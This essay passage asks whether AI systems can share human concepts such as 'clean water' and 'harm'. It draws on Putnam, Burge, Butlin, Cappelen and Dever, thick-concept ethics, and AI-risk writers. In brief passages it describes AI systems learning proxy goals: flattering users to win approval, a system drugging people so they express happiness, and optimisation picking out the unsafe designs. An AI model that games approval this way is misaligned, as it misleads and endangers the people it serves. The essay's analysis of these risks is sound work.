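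This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would arrive at human values on its own, but a machine can learn things it would never have invented. English spelling is also the product of a long series of accidents, and language models spell very well because they have seen so much of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with an analogy. An excellent actress could learn to predict each individual drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse. In their view, a language model that predicts kind people need not be kind either. But the actress still has the concept of drunkenness, since she knows who is drunk and how drunk they are. The analogy therefore supports a difference in motives better than a difference in concepts.

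*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* makes a stronger case for different concepts. It argues that training tends to produce whatever simple mechanism gives good results at the time. Squirrels, for example, hoard nuts without planning for winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. In an ordinary river, a beaver and an engineer would agree about nearly every leak, so it took an artificial one to show that the beaver was responding to the sound.

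Similarly, a sweet taste was a good sign of nourishing food until people could make sweets and, later, sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same will happen with AI systems. If people rate a system's answers, "be helpful" and "get the person to say you are helpful" may fit the ratings equally well. They believe current models have partly learned the second goal, citing the models' habit of flattering users. If systems gain more power, the gap between the two goals could become much wider. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, from AI Frontiers, describes a system that discovers it can best achieve its goal by drugging people so that they express happiness.

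The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), takes the core of the argument to be that training reveals little about what a mind will want outside the training context. Several critics think the comparison with evolution makes this look more certain than it is. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), points out that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers, by contrast, can expose a system to human values directly and penalise behaviour they dislike. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, has suggested that animal breeding is a better analogy. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, he expects this would plausibly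 hold until the people being bred were far more capable than anyone today.

These replies weaken the prediction that training will almost certainly go wrong, but less so when the people giving feedback can't see the problem. If raters can't detect arsenic, they will reward contaminated designs along with clean ones, and their feedback won't train the system to tell them apart.

### Concepts that depend on the judge

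In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if his own view were wrong. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI system's thoughts were "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In the extreme case, Wentworth says, human concepts would have no faithful translation into the system's terms, perhaps because any translation would be too long to fit inside it. People then couldn't give the system reliable instructions or learn much by looking inside it. He thinks a milder version is more realistic, in which translations exist but are so long that training would have to be extremely precise to instil them. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

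One commenter pointed out that, in the extreme case, a system that could not translate any human concepts would learn nothing from human science books. It would have to work out physics through its own experiments, which would take a long time.

Yudkowsky's own comment on the post is more moderate than his earlier statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects a poorer match for concepts about actions and what can be done with things, and the poorest for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the internal make-up of whoever is judging. His example is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on the mind that reads it, although people tend to treat easiness as a property of the proof. A system that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept, or might have several that divide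 things up differently. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective.

An ordinary concept can be written as a function C(x), whose verdict depends only on the case x, and a reflective one as C(x, j), where j is the make-up of the judge. Arsenic concentration is an ordinary concept because it comes out the same whoever measures it, while "harmless to things like me" is reflective. Hard tap water is fine for people but leaves scale in cooling pipes, so a machine that judged water by its effect on its own hardware would reject water that people drink, even though both were following the same rule.

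It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One commenter listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that are not, but Martin Randall disagreed. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while Randall would say that they had. The answer depends on how much weight each person gives to religion, law and tradition. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether two people have the same problem with each other, since their brains differ too, and how much difference is too much. Another commenter pointed out that people share a brain architecture, which explains why the gap between them should be smaller, but not how large a gap must be to cause trouble.

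A more basic objection is that a judge can learn another judge's standards. Ebenezer Dukakis thought he could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without consulting his own sense of ease. In the notation above, a system can work out C(x, human) if it has a good enough model of people. Lucius Bushnaq added that any system that must predict human behaviour will benefit from explicit variables for human values. He would include values people profess but don't live up to, because those also affect what people say and do.

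Wentworth later agreed that an AI system would not use "easy to understand" the way people apply it to themselves. But "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that predicts people, and engineers could perhaps use it. This seems right, and it narrows Yudkowsky's claim considerably. A system can learn a reflective concept as a fact about people but may still lack it as its own standard, and the word alone won't show whether a verdict rests on that standard or on the system's knowledge of people.

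### Would a capable system know what people mean?

Evidence from language models makes this reply harder to dismiss. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), recalls older warnings about machines that take instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. Soares used the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally did what people intended, and that when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, it answered about as reliably as an ordinary person.

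He argues that people can learn GPT-4's judgments simply by asking. A system that understood human values but lied or kept silent about them would be much less useful. He thinks developers could soon use answers like GPT-4's as an adequate description of what people value, and that MIRI's researchers had expected this to be hard. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced systems to be ignorant of human values, and he doesn't conclude that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

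Barnett's argument also weakens one of Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrations of the danger. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists ways a system might interpret "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. These readings are all possible, but a capable language model could immediately identify them as ones that hardly anyone intends. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers could in theory point a system at whatever people are trying to do, without writing out every human preference, but they don't believe that current methods can achieve this.

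Their warning about partial success is harder to answer. They write that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that its behaviour may change once it has a far wider range of options. A person who judges an answer reasonable learns little about the rare cases in which the system is wrong, and a system that searches through many options may tend to select those cases.

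### How selection magnifies disagreement

In the earlier example, the system accepts 5,000 designs for water-treatment plants, and the person rejects 50 of them because of arsenic. If the person is right, 1% of the accepted designs are unsafe. A town that picked 50 of the accepted designs at random would probably get at most one unsafe plant, and half of one on average.

Now suppose the system picks the 50 cheapest designs instead. Removing arsenic costs money, and 40 of the unsafe designs are among the cheapest 50 because they leave out that stage. So 80% of the system's choices are unsafe, although it and the person still agree about 99% of all the designs.

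The general formula is simple. Let e be the unsafe share of the accepted designs, q the fraction of them that the system picks, and h the fraction of the unsafe ones that end up among its picks. Then:

unsafe share of the picks = h × e / q

Here e is 0.01, q is 50/5,000 = 0.01, and h is 40/50 = 0.8, so the result is 0.8. A less selective system would pick a smaller share of unsafe options. If it picked the cheapest 500, at most 50 of them, or 10%, could be unsafe.

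Better agreement helps, but a wider search can cancel the benefit. If only 0.1% of the accepted designs were unsafe, 5,000 accepted designs would include five unsafe ones, which could make up at most 10% of the 50 picks. But 50,000 accepted designs would include 50 unsafe ones, which could make up all the picks. This is why pessimists worry more as systems become more capable, even if the systems' judgments also improve.

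The calculation assumes that the errors are correlated with whatever the system is optimising. If cost had nothing to do with safety, h would equal q on average and the unsafe share would stay at 1%. If all the unsafe designs were expensive, picking the cheapest would remove every one of them. In this example the errors are linked to low cost because removing arsenic costs money, and a criterion that ignores arsenic gives no credit for removing it. Many safety measures cost money, so this link is probably common, though not universal. With adversarial examples, a deliberate search for inputs that fool an image classifier targets the errors directly.

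It also assumes that nobody checks the chosen designs. A person who tested all 50 for arsenic would find the 40 unsafe ones, with far fewer tests than the original 10,000 designs would need. A less reliable inspection that caught nine in ten of the unsafe designs and passed all the safe ones would let 14 through, and four of those, or 29%, would still be unsafe. The town could also ask for a design that is merely cheap enough. Joe Carlsmith argues more broadly in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that people need not build systems whose goals would have to withstand extreme optimisation.

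Checking works for arsenic because people know to look for it. It would not catch the unmeasured compound in the earlier case, because water containing that compound passes all 22 tests. If the system can detect the compound, people might still learn of it by asking the system how the 50 chosen designs differ from the rest. They would need an honest answer they could understand, and would have to decide for themselves whether water containing the compound should count as clean.

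## The view that a concept can be shared without sharing features

Nobody can see or taste arsenic in well water at the levels that slowly make people ill. Chemists measure it with instruments and compare the result with the World Health Organization's guideline value of 10 micrograms per litre. Most people who ask for clean water couldn't run the test and have never heard of the guideline, but they would not want to drink water that failed it. Their concept of clean water therefore already depends on a feature they can't perceive and on experts who can detect it.

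Externalists in the philosophy of language conclude from cases like this that what a word refers to depends on the world and on other speakers, as well as on the criteria in the speaker's head. If they are right, a person and an AI system could recognise clean water by quite different features and still share the concept.

A real example comes from Bangladesh, where the government and aid agencies promoted shallow wells from the 1970s so that people could stop drinking from ponds and rivers full of microbes. People called the well water safe. In the 1990s, tests revealed dangerous amounts of arsenic in a large share of the wells. Hardly anyone concluded that the water had been safe before the tests. People had wanted water that would not make them ill, and they had been wrong about which wells provided it. They had judged water much like the system described earlier, which checks for a filter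 and a chlorine stage but misses arsenic. Yet it would be odd to say they had lacked the concept of safe water.

### Water on Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) gives the best-known argument for externalism. It argues that two long-held philosophical assumptions cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things.

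Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, XYZ seems exactly like water. In 1750, a man called Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts when they said "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called its seas "water", he would have been mistaken, although scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the mistake.

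He explains this by the way people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that anything else counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what people call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition. It may take any amount of research to settle whether another sample is the same liquid. Speakers can therefore fix what "water" refers to long before anyone knows what the samples have in common.

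The two Oscars use the same features but refer to different things, whereas the more pressing question for AI systems is whether a person and a machine can use different features and refer to the same thing. Putnam's remarks about experts are more useful here. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and has the same idea of both trees. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference. Similarly, some people wear gold rings, some sell them and a few know how to test them, but they all use "gold" for the same metal. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and he compares such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

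Not every word works this way. Putnam mentions that nobody needs an expert for "chair". "Arsenic" clearly works like "gold". "Clean water" does too when the question is what the water contains, but less clearly when the question is how much contamination people should tolerate.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Tyler Burge extended the argument from chemical substances to social conventions. He describes a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

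Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. In that community, Burge argues, the man has no beliefs about arthritis. He could hardly have picked up the notion, since nobody around him uses the word to mean arthritis. His belief about his thigh concerns a broader category of ailments, and may well be true. Only the people around him differ, so what he believes must depend partly on them. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge therefore thinks it is misleading of Putnam to say that meanings are not in the head, because they are in the head, even though which meanings they are depends partly on what lies outside it.

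The first man accepts that he made a mistake instead of telling the doctor that they use the word differently, which suggests that he meant to use it as other people do. This is evidence against the possible objection that he had a private concept, covering joints and thighs alike, and was right by his own standard. Externalism of some kind is now the usual view, and the philosopher Sarah Sawyer goes so far as to say "We're all externalists now" in the New Statesman (2025).

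Burge's two cases suggest two ways of describing the filter-and-chlorine system when it accepts a plant that draws on an arsenic-bearing well. It may mean what everyone else means by "clean" and have a false belief about the plant. Or its word may have a different extension, in which case its verdict is true by its own standard. Its past verdicts fit both descriptions, so its response to a laboratory report of the arsenic is better evidence. If it withdraws the verdict and starts checking other wells for arsenic, it behaves like Burge's patient. If it changes its verdict on that one plant and otherwise carries on as before, the case for a shared concept is weaker. An image classifier with fixed weights can't respond to a correction. Its developers can retrain it, but then the developers are deferring to the chemists, not the classifier itself.

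### Whether a chatbot can defer

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots could acquire human concepts through language even if they had no senses. He separates the content of a concept, meaning what it refers to, from a thinker's conception, the information that thinker connects with it. An expert on Leibniz has a far richer conception of him than a beginner, but both are thinking about the same man. A chatbot's conception of a headache would be stranger than any beginner's, since it might know the textbook account thoroughly without ever having felt pain.

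Butlin thinks a system can share the concept of a rash only if it represents rashes and not just the word "rash". In his view, whether it does depends on its function. A medical chatbot's function is to diagnose patients, and it will usually fail if it is wrong about a patient's skin. The only function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to predict the next word. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without any helpful context, but Butlin thought it might have done so by representing which sentences are common. People could use GPT-3 for other things, but he holds that only the purposes that shaped a system's development determine what it represents.

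This verdict applies less well to language models that developers have trained further to give helpful answers or write working software. Purposes outside language have shaped these models, so by Butlin's test they are closer to his medical chatbot. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that large language models appear to have some understanding of language.

Butlin describes several ways in which a chatbot's concepts could take their content from human words. One is deference. Suppose a chatbot knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and uses the word for a patient's marker-pen drawing. The patient corrects it, and from then on it uses the word as people do. Another way is to treat a new word as guaranteed to refer to whatever others use it for. Someone who first hears of an architectural genre called "prairie style" gains a concept of it at once, however little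 they know about it.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan suggested a further way, which Butlin also adopts. They thought a concept gets its content from what it tracks, and people can track things through each other. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can still track curlews with the help of a friend who can. A chatbot could track headaches in the same way, through patients who report them.

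All of this seems right about reference, but correcting the chatbot about marker pens doesn't determine how it will classify henna or a coloured-in scar. A person given the same correction would probably know how to classify both, because they have some idea why people distinguish tattoos from drawings. The chatbot may or may not have learned why people make that distinction.

Some philosophers would object that nobody can have the concept of pain or of red without having experienced it. Butlin answers with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can surely understand the sentence "rashes are typically red". He also mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but earned a degree and wrote books.

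Studies of people born blind give this answer some support. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and order animals by appearance. The blind and the sighted largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest of these properties to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer many of their answers from the kind of animal and where it lived, which are poor guides to colour.

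In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. They explained these expectations in similar ways and drew similar conclusions about the colours of made-up objects. The blind participants had learned from other people what sort of thing colour is and what it is for, without learning which colour every object is.

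On an externalist view, "yellow" refers to the same colour whoever says it. The studies suggest that language can also pass on a good deal of understanding to people who lack the relevant sense. They don't show that language would do the same between people and machines, because the blind and sighted participants had similar brains and bodies and lived in the same society, which gave them many other ways to work out what the colour words were for.

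### Comparing maps of colour

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing concepts by the internal states of the systems that have them. The internal state of a network with three units can be plotted as a point in a space with three axes, one for each unit's activity. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate the idea with a surface that divides such a space into regions. Each region is a concept, and the point at its centre is the prototype, or most typical example. Two networks would then share a concept if it had the same position relative to the other concepts in each network.

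Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this requires some way to tell when two spaces are the same. Brains and networks differ in how many units they have and how the units are connected. Defining two spaces as the same when their axes mean the same thing would assume the sameness of meaning that the theory set out to explain.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), answered that only the distances between points matter, not the axes. They showed two networks the same samples, recorded each network's internal state for every sample, and measured the distance between every pair of states within each network. They then correlated the two sets of distances. If one network places red and purple 1 unit apart, purple and green 4, and red and green 5, and another has distances of 2, 8 and 10 for the same pairs, the correlation is a perfect 1, even if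 one network has three units and the other has ten.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four forms, which they thought of as the sensory systems of different species. Three forms recorded how much light each sample reflected at different wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits, or as smooth bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth, which they called sequential, gave only the sample's number in the list. The networks could still learn from it because the list was arranged by colour.

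Networks that received the samples in the same form developed very similar internal distances, with correlations above 0.87. Comparisons between networks that received different forms gave these results.

| Forms compared | Correlation between the inputs | Correlation between the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals and bumps | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary digits and either of these | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
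| List numbers and any of the others | Almost none | Somewhat lower |

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of units in the middle layer from 1 to 10. Networks with only one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, size made little difference, and networks that received the same form of input had an average correlation of 0.934. But the correlation between networks that received the light readings and networks that received a version of the list numbers was only about 0.3. They thought shorter training was the most likely reason.

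The result is much more encouraging for networks that receive the same information in different notations than for the pair that used different features. Three of the four "species" were already fairly similar before training, and all four learned from the same five labels, which would push their internal states towards the same grouping. The networks that relied on list numbers could not judge a new sample until someone who could see its colour had placed it correctly on the list. Their agreement with the others was confined to a familiar range of 627 cases.

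Churchland nevertheless considered the work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), replied that he had confused two kinds of space. An axis in Laakso and Cottrell's space stands for the activity of a unit, while an axis in a space of meanings stands for a property such as hardness. Similar patterns of activity needn't have similar meanings. They imagine one person who thinks about rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight, and another who agrees on all three but also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

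They also doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone could measure it. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but the word "dead" does not apply. A landscape with a tiger may look very like one without, and telling the two apart is a large part of what minds are for. Two glasses of water may differ only in a trace of arsenic, and a system whose concept of clean water was merely similar to a person's might miss that difference.

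*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) sets out a closely related and now widely used method for comparing brains with computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about how the systems work.

Both sides of the dispute rely on links to the world. Laakso and Cottrell could compare the distances only because they knew which sample had produced each internal state. If red things give an axis its meaning by causing activity along it, Fodor and Lepore ask, why shouldn't dogs give the concept of a dog its meaning in the same way? If dogs do, the concept's position in a space doesn't make it a concept of dogs.

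### Translation without a dictionary

Quine was more sceptical about whether words have definite meanings for others to share. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that nothing further would make one of them correct.

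Quine's rival translations fit everything that anyone says equally well, whereas Goodman's "grue" and "green" differ in a way that can be observed, since a green emerald first examined after the chosen date is not grue. This makes Quine's puzzle less worrying for someone who has to drink the water. If a system's word "clean" could equally well mean "made up of clean parts", the difference would not matter for any well. The filter-and-chlorine criterion is dangerous because it classifies some wells differently from the human concept of "clean", including many that nobody has yet asked about.

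Donald Davidson drew a more optimistic conclusion from the problem of translation. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that an interpreter who starts from nothing has to assume that the speaker is right about most things. Otherwise the interpreter could not connect the speaker's words with things in the world, such as a passing rabbit. If none of the speaker's sounds could be translated, there would be little reason to think of them as a language. Davidson concluded that we cannot make sense of a creature that has a language but whose concepts are wholly beyond translation.

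He thought partial failures of translation were possible but ambiguous. In his example, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one of them calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast is or may use the word "yawl" differently, and an interpreter has to choose whichever explanation makes better sense of everything else the speaker says and does. The same choice arises over the 100 water designs on which the person and the system disagree. Their agreement on the other 9,900 is a good reason to translate the system's word as "clean" and to treat the 100 as mistakes by one or the other. That reason would weaken if the disputed cases turned out to follow a consistent rule of the system's own.

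### Contents that people lack

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think Davidson's method might fail with AI systems. An interpreter might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that no human category matched how it sorted them. Cappelen and Dever call content that human language cannot express "alien". Davidson's method might also be impossible to apply at all, because it works out what speakers mean from their beliefs and desires, and some AI systems may have no desires and only something loosely like beliefs.

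In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an undiscovered disease, in which case it only needs a name. But it may cut across categories such as disease and violence so thoroughly that people would not know what kind of thing to look for.

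The researchers in this story at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that keeps redesigning the maps it makes. It eventually combines distance, time and politics in ways that nobody can read, and people might no longer recognise the results as maps.

A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" in fluent English could still mean something alien by it. To know whether the output means that Lucie is high risk, one needs an account of what gives the system's outputs their meaning, which philosophers call a metasemantics. Cappelen and Dever stress that this account could be different for machines. Externalism fits human languages because people defer to experts and care where a name came from. If people ignored corrections, a word might mean only what each speaker associated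 with it. The meaning of a sentence from GPT-3 might even depend on how the web archive that supplied much of its training text chose and stored its pages.

Putnam's and Burge's conclusions apply to AI systems only within limits, because a system doesn't acquire human meanings just by producing human words. Something about how it was built, or how it responds to people, has to connect its words to theirs. To illustrate that not every connection is enough, Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because of the arrangement of its quartz crystals. Whatever gives a system's outputs their meaning must help explain what meanings do, such as guiding action or making it possible to assess the system's behavior.

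### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with a system whose contents people lack. In one, which they call bridging, people keep their own concepts and look for the ones that correspond best to the system's. The match may be a similar concept, or one that covers part of the same content, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. If neither exists, people can look for a concept that does the same job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so no description can translate it exactly, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

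With integration, people acquire the system's concept themselves, usually by giving it a new word. Cappelen and Dever use "gloobish" for whatever makes a system's red light flash. If people define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", the word is easy to introduce but nearly useless. Cappelen and Dever compare this definition to defining an English word to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek learns nothing about the poem by using that word. They call this kind of definition semantic deference, because the deference is part of the word's meaning.

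People instead need metasemantic deference, in which they rely on the system to fix what the word refers to, and the word then means that property. On Putnam's account, for example, "elm" means elm, not "whatever botanists call an elm". But it is unclear whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring may involve respecting someone's knowledge, and a machine may not have knowledge in the ordinary sense. Even if this kind of deference passes meanings from one person to another, it might not pass them from a machine to a person.

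Someone who learns the word "gloobish" only by watching the light can't tell whether a new case is gloobish until the light flashes, however the word gets its meaning. They are like a person born blind who asks others which fruit is yellow, except that they may have no idea what gloobishness is for. Researchers who coin words for machine concepts therefore have to teach people more than the words themselves.

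### Telling a system not to cause harm

Cappelen and Dever apply their ideas to a rule based on Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. Nobody can give exactly this rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm, but Cappelen and Dever don't think people would have to give up on it. People could look for a concept in the system that is suitably related to harm, check whether facts about human flourishing help to fix what it means, and compare its role for the system with the role that the difference between good and bad lives plays for people. The search would involve ethics as well as the theory of meaning.

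This frames the problem sensibly but does not yet provide a method. Many poor substitutes would pass the first check. For example, a concept of hospital admissions depends on facts about human flourishing, but a system that used it in place of harm might keep sick people away from hospitals. The second check would rule out this concept only if someone looked at how the system used it in cases where admissions are a poor measure of harm.

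Suppose, however, that deference works and the system's word "harm" refers to harm. When a person objects to one of its plans, the two are disagreeing about the same thing, and a laboratory report can show that one of them is wrong. This is an advantage over a system whose word means something else, provided that the deferring system responds to the report. But the deferring system's judgment in new cases may be no better than before. If a town builds the 50 cheapest designs its system accepts, 40 will still have arsenic in the water, whether the system has the wrong concept of clean water or the right concept and false beliefs.

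Deference is also harder when experts disagree about something that instruments can't settle. In 1993, the World Health Organization lowered its guideline for arsenic in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. Bangladesh kept 50 as its national limit, partly because so many of its wells would have failed a stricter one. Chemists on both sides measure the same substance and use the same word for it. But philosophers disagree about whether "safe" has a fixed reference as "arsenic" does. Some have built a version of Putnam's story, called Moral Twin Earth, to argue that moral words do not. A well with 30 micrograms per litre meets Bangladesh's limit but exceeds the WHO guideline, so a system that defers to experts has to choose which experts to follow.

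## Whether value words are harder to share than other words

Chemists who agree on how much arsenic a well contains can still disagree about whether its water is safe, because "safe" both describes the water and recommends it. Some philosophers think words like this are harder for outsiders to learn than words like "arsenic".

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call a concept thick if it combines description with evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "bad" and "ought", which involve little description. Calling someone selfish normally criticises them, but it also describes them as putting their own interests ahead of other people's. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, thought that the facts determine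 whether such a concept applies, and that when it does, this often gives someone a reason to act.

"Clean" and "safe" work in much the same way as the standard examples, and many of the facts they depend on are about people. Nitrate in well water can be dangerous to a bottle-fed baby at levels that adults tolerate. Chloramine, which many cities use to disinfect tap water, is harmless to drink at the usual doses but can destroy a kidney patient's red blood cells if it gets through a dialysis machine. "Safe" also depends on how much risk people accept. The World Health Organization calls its guideline of 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre provisional, partly because lower levels are hard to achieve.

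Some philosophers call a concept interest-relative if its point comes from a human interest or concern. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Pekka Väyrynen suggests "funny", "tasty" and perhaps "knife" as examples. "Safe" seems to be another. A creature immune to poison would have little use for a concept of safe drinking water, although it could learn which water poisons people.

If the facts alone settled whether a thick word applied, a learner might not need to understand the evaluation. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that "rude" works this way. She thought it inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect but deny that it is rude, and compared this to accepting that something is a dried plum but denying that it is a prune. A common reply is that the same reasoning gives bad results for words that express values people reject. Someone can accept that a dance is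 an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd, because they see nothing wrong with it. Officials in Bangladesh can accept that a well's water contains 30 micrograms of arsenic per litre and deny that it is unsafe. Foot's comparison is less convincing when people disagree about the standard itself.

### Cases with nothing in common

John McDowell argued in 1981 that value concepts may not be separable into a description and an attitude. If "safe" could be separated this way, an AI system could learn the description and leave the attitude to people. McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own concept of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share the community's values. If the concept were separable, its description would fit exactly the right acts, so the outsider could learn the description alone and then classify new acts correctly. McDowell thought that nobody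 could do this without understanding what the community saw in those acts. If he was right, the concept can't be separated.

The argument is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. But the acts that a value word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using the word. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless. Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing pain during a spinal tap is not. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing chocolate to a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate anyway.

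Supervenience alone does little to help a learner. Suppose the safety of a water supply depends on twenty yes-or-no facts. They can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, about a million, and supervenience guarantees only that each combination has one verdict. Someone who has seen 10,000 combinations has seen fewer than 1% of them and can judge the rest only by knowing which similarities matter. If "safe" were shapeless, similarities among the twenty facts would not be a reliable guide.

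### Learning from a finite number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith stress in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) how strongly descriptive information affects moral judgments. We might judge an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it also saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died because of it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument against shapelessness, as Tsu (2012) reports it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is that people learn words from a limited number of examples but can apply them to new cases. They think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have picked up even if it is enormously complex. They allow that it might be an either-or pattern. Suppose there were only four games, and the first two shared property F₁, the middle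 two F₂ and the last two F₃. No property would be common to all four, but every game would have F₁, F₂ or F₃. They add that words apply because of how things are. If right acts had no pattern at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that people call them "right" so consistently.

Tsu thinks this does not refute shapelessness. He cites the philosopher Jay Garfield and objects that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that hardly anyone has tried to state one for "game". This objection now looks weak, because neural networks routinely learn patterns that nobody can state.

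Tsu also draws on research into how people use concepts. People recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare cases with typical examples instead of looking for a property that all birds share. They also use rules that have exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly. These findings are good reasons to doubt that every concept depends on a common property. But a machine can also learn to use typical examples and rules with exceptions, so the findings do not give good reason to think that McDowell's outsider would fail.

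Another of Tsu's replies, closer to McDowell's own view, is that people may be able to apply a concept to new cases because they share a way of life, and with it a sense of which cases are similar. Tsu describes an older adult who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese person would see this as an act of filial piety, he says, but someone from elsewhere might watch several such dances, notice what they had in common and still not understand why they were pious. Yet the scene resembles an old Chinese story about a man who dressed up and played like a child to keep his parents from feeling old. An outsider who hears the story can begin to recognise other acts of filial piety, so people can apparently learn the point of a concept without growing up with it.

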